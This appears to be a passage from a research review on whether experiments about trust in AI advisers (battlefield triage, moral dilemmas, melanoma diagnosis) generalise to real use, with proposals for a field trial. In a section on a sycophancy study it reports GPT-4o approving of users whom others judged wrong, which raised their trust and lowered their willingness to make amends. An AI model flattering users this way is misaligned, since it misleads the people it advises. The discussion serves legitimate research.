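Kitware also describes the aim of the phase as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the AI acts without a person supervising each decision. In 2023 Turek expected the research to support both full automation and systems that people could override. An override makes delegation less risky, because a medic can let the adviser decide and still block a decision the medic finds unacceptable. Medics' preference for one adviser over another cannot show whether they would give up that safeguard. To test that, an experiment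 would have to offer them the same adviser with and without an override and let them refuse both.

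## How far the results carry over to real use

Even if researchers let medics override an adviser, the experiment would still be a simulation, because nobody can responsibly let an untested AI decide which real casualty to treat first. Researchers can make the simulation more realistic by adding noise, interruptions and an adviser that answers questions, but each addition makes it harder to vary only the adviser's priorities. Mitchell (2012) describes the same trade-off in social and organisational psychology, where tightly controlled experiments identify causes well but leave doubt about whether the findings hold elsewhere.

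An experiment can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. A casualty in virtual reality is more lifelike than one described in writing, but a medic may still see the exercise as a test to pass. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that how well results generalise depends on what the situation means to participants rather than on how realistic it looks.

### Which way each gap may bias the result

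An artificial feature of an experiment may change how much people trust advisers in general, or how much more they trust one that matches them. Suppose medics rate a matching adviser 7 and a mismatched one 6 in an experiment, but would rate them 5 and 4 in the field. The experiment overstates trust by 2 points but correctly measures the effect of alignment, which is 1 point in both settings.

People without medical training have little basis for doubting any triage adviser, so they may rely more than medics would on both matching and mismatched advisers. Studies of lay people could understate the effect of alignment on medics, who might object more strongly to a mismatch because they notice departures from their training. They could also overstate it, because medics' shared training might leave fewer differences to notice. The triage results show no clear sign of a large bias in either direction.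 The link between trust and how well the adviser matched the participant was similarly weak among the medics studied by McVay and colleagues and the civilians studied by Smith and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured the match differently.

Participants in these experiments have no real stakes in the outcome. Workload pushes real users to delegate more and fear of blame pushes them to delegate less, so hypothetical delegation rates may be too high or too low. In a survey by Keswani and colleagues, the importance of an adviser's other qualities rose more with the stakes than the importance of alignment did, so experiments may also overstate how much alignment matters by comparison. On the other hand, volunteers may skim the advice and miss real differences between advisers.

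A synthetic adviser that always follows its priorities probably makes alignment look more important than it would be in real use. Suppose two advisers have opposite priorities, and participants see only cases in which those priorities lead to different choices. A participant who always decides by the first adviser's priorities agrees with that adviser in 100% of cases and with the second in none. If each adviser departs from its priorities in a random 20% of cases, as a language model might, the participant agrees with the first in 80% of cases and with the second in 20%, so the difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60.

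Participants in these experiments had few encounters with an adviser. Park and colleagues showed them eight dilemmas, and Bhat, Shi and colleagues gave students three missions. Over several months, users would see a matching adviser make mistakes, and its early appeal might fade. They might also need months to notice a mismatch, because the cases that reveal it are rarer in ordinary work than in the experiments. The small number of encounters could therefore bias the results in either direction.

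The British trials presented an AI as a human medic. An experiment on everyday quarrels suggests how this may affect participants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 801 people imagine being in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. An AI generated every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants rated the writer's competence and reliability 0.56 points higher, and its morality 1.09 points higher, than the other participants did on a scale from 0 to 7. The supposed source did not detectably affect how much the replies changed participants' views of who was right.

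If triage works the same way, the disguise made medics more willing to delegate in general but may not have distorted the comparison between aligned and misaligned advisers. That assumption is very uncertain, because nobody in the quarrel experiment was delegating a decision.

### Open problems turned into closed ones

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to how experiments frame decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

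Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the possible options and outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which some are unknown or unknowable. They argue that many experiments turn large-world problems into small-world ones. Working out the goals and options is often the hardest part of a real decision, but in these experiments the researcher does it, and the participant only has to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

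It also hides ways of handling a difficult choice other than delegation, such as following a rule or taking a small step that is easy to reverse. Benk and Sokol therefore want researchers to study whether AI can help people choose a strategy and work out their goals, as well as pick an option.

They mainly criticize research on whether people trust an AI as much as it deserves, which requires a standard for judging whether its advice is correct. Experiments on dilemmas without right answers avoid that part of the criticism, but they still fix the options in advance. Cohn and colleagues gave medics five possible actions, and Park and colleagues wrote advice for or against going to Maya's party, when a tired friend might prefer to go for an hour. An adviser can rank the listed options exactly as its user would and still be unhelpful because it never suggests another one.

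A closed list of options may make a matching adviser look more useful than it would be in real use, because the researcher has already settled any disagreement about what the problem is. Benk and Sokol present an argument without experimental evidence, so the size of this bias is unknown. Researchers could measure it by letting a random half of participants add their own options before any adviser responds, then checking whether the matching adviser keeps its advantage.

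Benk and Sokol point out that an AI may change a user's beliefs, preferences or goals. A profile of the user taken before the first conversation may therefore no longer fit after the fiftieth. The match between user and adviser could also improve without any change to the adviser, if the user's views shift toward those it expresses.

### When an artificial task reverses people's preferences

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's opinions of an AI depend on what they have to do with it. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. It was right 75% of the time, and its six errors always came at the same points in the series. It explained its judgments by showing four similar meals for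 half of the photographs and by listing the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

In one experiment, participants learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. In the other experiment, participants made that decision themselves. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw both kinds of explanation.

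| | Predicting the AI's decision (183 people) | Deciding with the AI's help (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI that showed similar meals, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust in the AI that listed ingredients, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |

The preference reversed among participants who made their own decisions. They also trusted the AI that listed ingredients more than the one that showed similar meals, although they were worse at catching its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time if it listed ingredients and 63% of the time if it showed similar meals. When it was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, which did not differ significantly.

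Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision, but can ignore it when making their own. A smaller study of 11 people is consistent with this. They made their own decisions, but did so while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as had most people in the prediction task.

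The two main experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and in whether participants knew the true fat content, so attention may not explain the whole reversal. Even in the more realistic task, online workers judged photographs of other people's food. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

Experiments on alignment may make people study reasons they would skip at work. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants read three short replies side by side and probably paid more attention to the reasons than a busy person would. This should have made any effect of shared reasons easier to detect, so finding none is slightly more informative than it would otherwise be, even though the replies were hard to tell apart. Asking participants to predict an adviser's next recommendation is also a proxy task, which is another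 reason to leave that check until after the main measures.

### What researchers need before they call a decision flawed

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers cannot blame a poor decision on human bias unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the researchers will score each combination, and enough about the evidence to estimate how likely each outcome is.

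One of their examples is a study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Suppose a participant gains $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking a delayed one. Turning down a flight costs $0.50 if it leaves on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. If the chance of a delay is 40%, the expected results are:

booking = 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $1 = −$0.10

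not booking = −0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $0.80 = $0.02

The best choice is to turn down the flight, even though it will probably leave on time. A participant who doesn't know the payments might reasonably treat both mistakes as equally bad and book the flight. It would be unfair to call this a bias, because the participant would have had to guess the scoring rule to avoid it.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

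This criticism means that researchers can't use the kidney and triage dilemmas alone to show that shared values make people too trusting. It doesn't affect findings that people follow a like-minded adviser more often than other advisers.

Benk and Sokol agree that many decision tasks are underspecified. But they reject the idea that researchers can rigorously judge how well people decide only when the task is fully specified, because that would exclude the open problems they care about most. The two criticisms push researchers in opposite directions, so no single experiment can fully satisfy both. A flight-booking game with known payments is suitable for testing a claim about over-reliance, but testing what helps a medic in a confused situation requires a task in which the medic can redefine the problem.

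### Testing a cause without estimating its size

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, answered complaints about artificial experiments by arguing that researchers often do not intend to generalise from the laboratory to real life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) similarly argued that when testing a theory, applicability outside the experiment matters less than other kinds of validity.

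Experiments with synthetic advisers can show that shared priorities can raise trust, provided that the researcher has held accuracy, wording and agreement constant. They can also provide evidence against a general theory. In one of the experiments by Bhat, Shi and colleagues, adapting the adviser to its user did not raise trust, which is evidence against the theory that such adaptation always does. This holds even though the soldiers were in a video game, because the theory is supposed to apply in every setting.

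Mook points out that artificial conditions can strengthen a conclusion. If people prefer a matching adviser after ten minutes with nothing at stake, the preference doesn't require long familiarity or fear of a bad outcome.

Mook's argument does not justify predictions about how many people will delegate in real use, or claims that alignment matters more than accuracy. A program like DARPA's, which aims at real delegation, needs evidence about what people do in real use as well as about what causes them to delegate.

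Experiments still need good controls, because without them they cannot identify a cause even in the laboratory. A null result in the laboratory is also limited evidence about real use, since shared values might begin to matter only when users have to live with the consequences.

### Two studies closer to use

An earlier version of the paper on everyday quarrels, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes one experiment with fixed replies and another with live conversations. Both compared an agreeable AI with a disapproving one.

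For the fixed replies, the researchers chose four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. The researchers used GPT-4o's answers as the approving replies and had it write disapproving ones in the same style, following a forum user's arguments. Each of 804 participants imagined being the person asking about one dispute and read one reply. The 2026 paper added the experiment in which some people believed the reply came from a human.

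In the live conversations, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They confirmed that the approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Other researchers could use the same kind of check to test whether a synthetic adviser behaves like the tools it represents.

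The table shows the estimated effect of an approving AI compared with a disapproving one. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other ratings are from 1 to 7.

| | Fixed replies (804 people) | Fixed replies, AI or supposed human (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
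| Trust in the adviser's competence and reliability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every effect went in the same direction in all three experiments. In live conversation, the effect on trust in the adviser's competence and reliability was almost as large as in the first experiment with fixed replies. The effect on how right people felt was only half as large, and the effect on their willingness to make amends was little more than a third as large. Results from fixed replies therefore predicted trust in the adviser better than they predicted how much it would change people's minds.

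The reason the effects shrank is less clear. The live experiment let participants reply to the adviser and replaced the earlier disputes with conflicts from their own lives, about which they may already have had firm views. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the two experiments with fixed replies gave different estimates even though they used many of the same texts.

These experiments tested the effect of an AI's approval, not of shared reasoning. They had no neutral adviser, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show whether approval raised trust or condemnation lowered it. Someone who dislikes an AI that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable might be happy with one that politely disagrees.

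*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) came closer to professional use by testing experts with a trained diagnostic model. The three-phase study, with 116 clinicians, used an AI that distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from moles and explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms. Its explanations closely matched those of dermatologists. Dermatologists trusted it more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses when they used it.

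The study by Chanda and colleagues was more realistic but controlled the AI's reasons less tightly. It compared an AI that gave specialist explanations with a conventional one, so dermatologists may have valued having a detailed explanation more than its resemblance to their own thinking. Testing reason alignment would require another AI that gave equally detailed and accurate explanations based on features dermatologists do not normally use.

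Chanda and colleagues also describe how people can assume an AI shares their reasons when it may not. Many medical AIs explain a diagnosis by highlighting part of an image. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the AI relied on it, although the AI may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark. Vague explanations can therefore make an adviser seem more like-minded than it is. Experts may also ignore explanations, as participants mostly did in an earlier large study that Chanda and colleagues cite.

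More trust is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In a later experiment with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 percentage points. If melanomas and moles were equally common, that would be about one more correct diagnosis per 36 images.

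A realistic test of an AI's accuracy in clinics does not by itself show how doctors would use it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI's diagnoses with those of dermatologists at several German centres, but did not investigate whether the AI would change how dermatologists managed their patients.

### From fixed replies to a field trial

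Fixed replies are the easiest place to start. With a crossed design and carefully matched replies, researchers can rule out better writing, greater accuracy or simple agreement as the cause of a preference.

Before moving to live conversation, researchers should test separately two changes that Cheng and colleagues made together. They could randomly assign participants to discuss either an imagined problem or their own, and to receive either one fixed reply or a conversation. If the effect shrinks only for people's own problems, the likely reason is personal involvement. If it shrinks only in conversation, the reason may be that participants can question the adviser.

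Researchers can then use a live model to test whether the effect survives follow-up questions and occasional inconsistency. They should score every transcript to see whether the model kept to its assigned priorities. If the effect disappears, the transcripts will help show whether the adviser lost its style or participants stopped caring about it. Repeated sessions with professionals who know they are using an AI can also rule out first impressions and the belief that the adviser is human as explanations. When the conversations concern participants' own lives, researchers should explain afterwards that they had assigned the AI's position, as Cheng and colleagues did, because participants might otherwise act on its advice.

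A field trial should begin with the advisers recording recommendations on real cases without showing them to the professionals, so researchers can check accuracy and alignment before the advice can affect anyone. If the advisers are safe enough to use, the researchers can randomly give some professionals an adviser fitted to them and others a general one, let everyone override the advice, and follow the professionals for months.

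The effect across all cases will probably look small. Suppose that in an experiment that uses only cases on which the two advisers differ, professionals follow the fitted adviser 80% of the time and the general one 60% of the time. If the advisers differ on only 16% of ordinary cases, and people treat them alike on the rest, the overall difference is 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 percentage points. Detecting it would take roughly 40 times as many decisions as detecting the 20-point difference. But if both advisers make a recommendation on every case in the trial, even when professionals don't see it, researchers can compare only the cases on which the advisers differ. They would then need to observe about six times as many decisions as in the experiment, since only 16% would be on such cases.

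Such a trial can rule out that the benefit fades with experience or exists only when nothing is at stake. A failure would be harder to explain, because colleagues talk to each other and people change how they work. If the fitted adviser has no advantage, the silent recommendations will still show whether it matched its user better than the general adviser did on ordinary cases.
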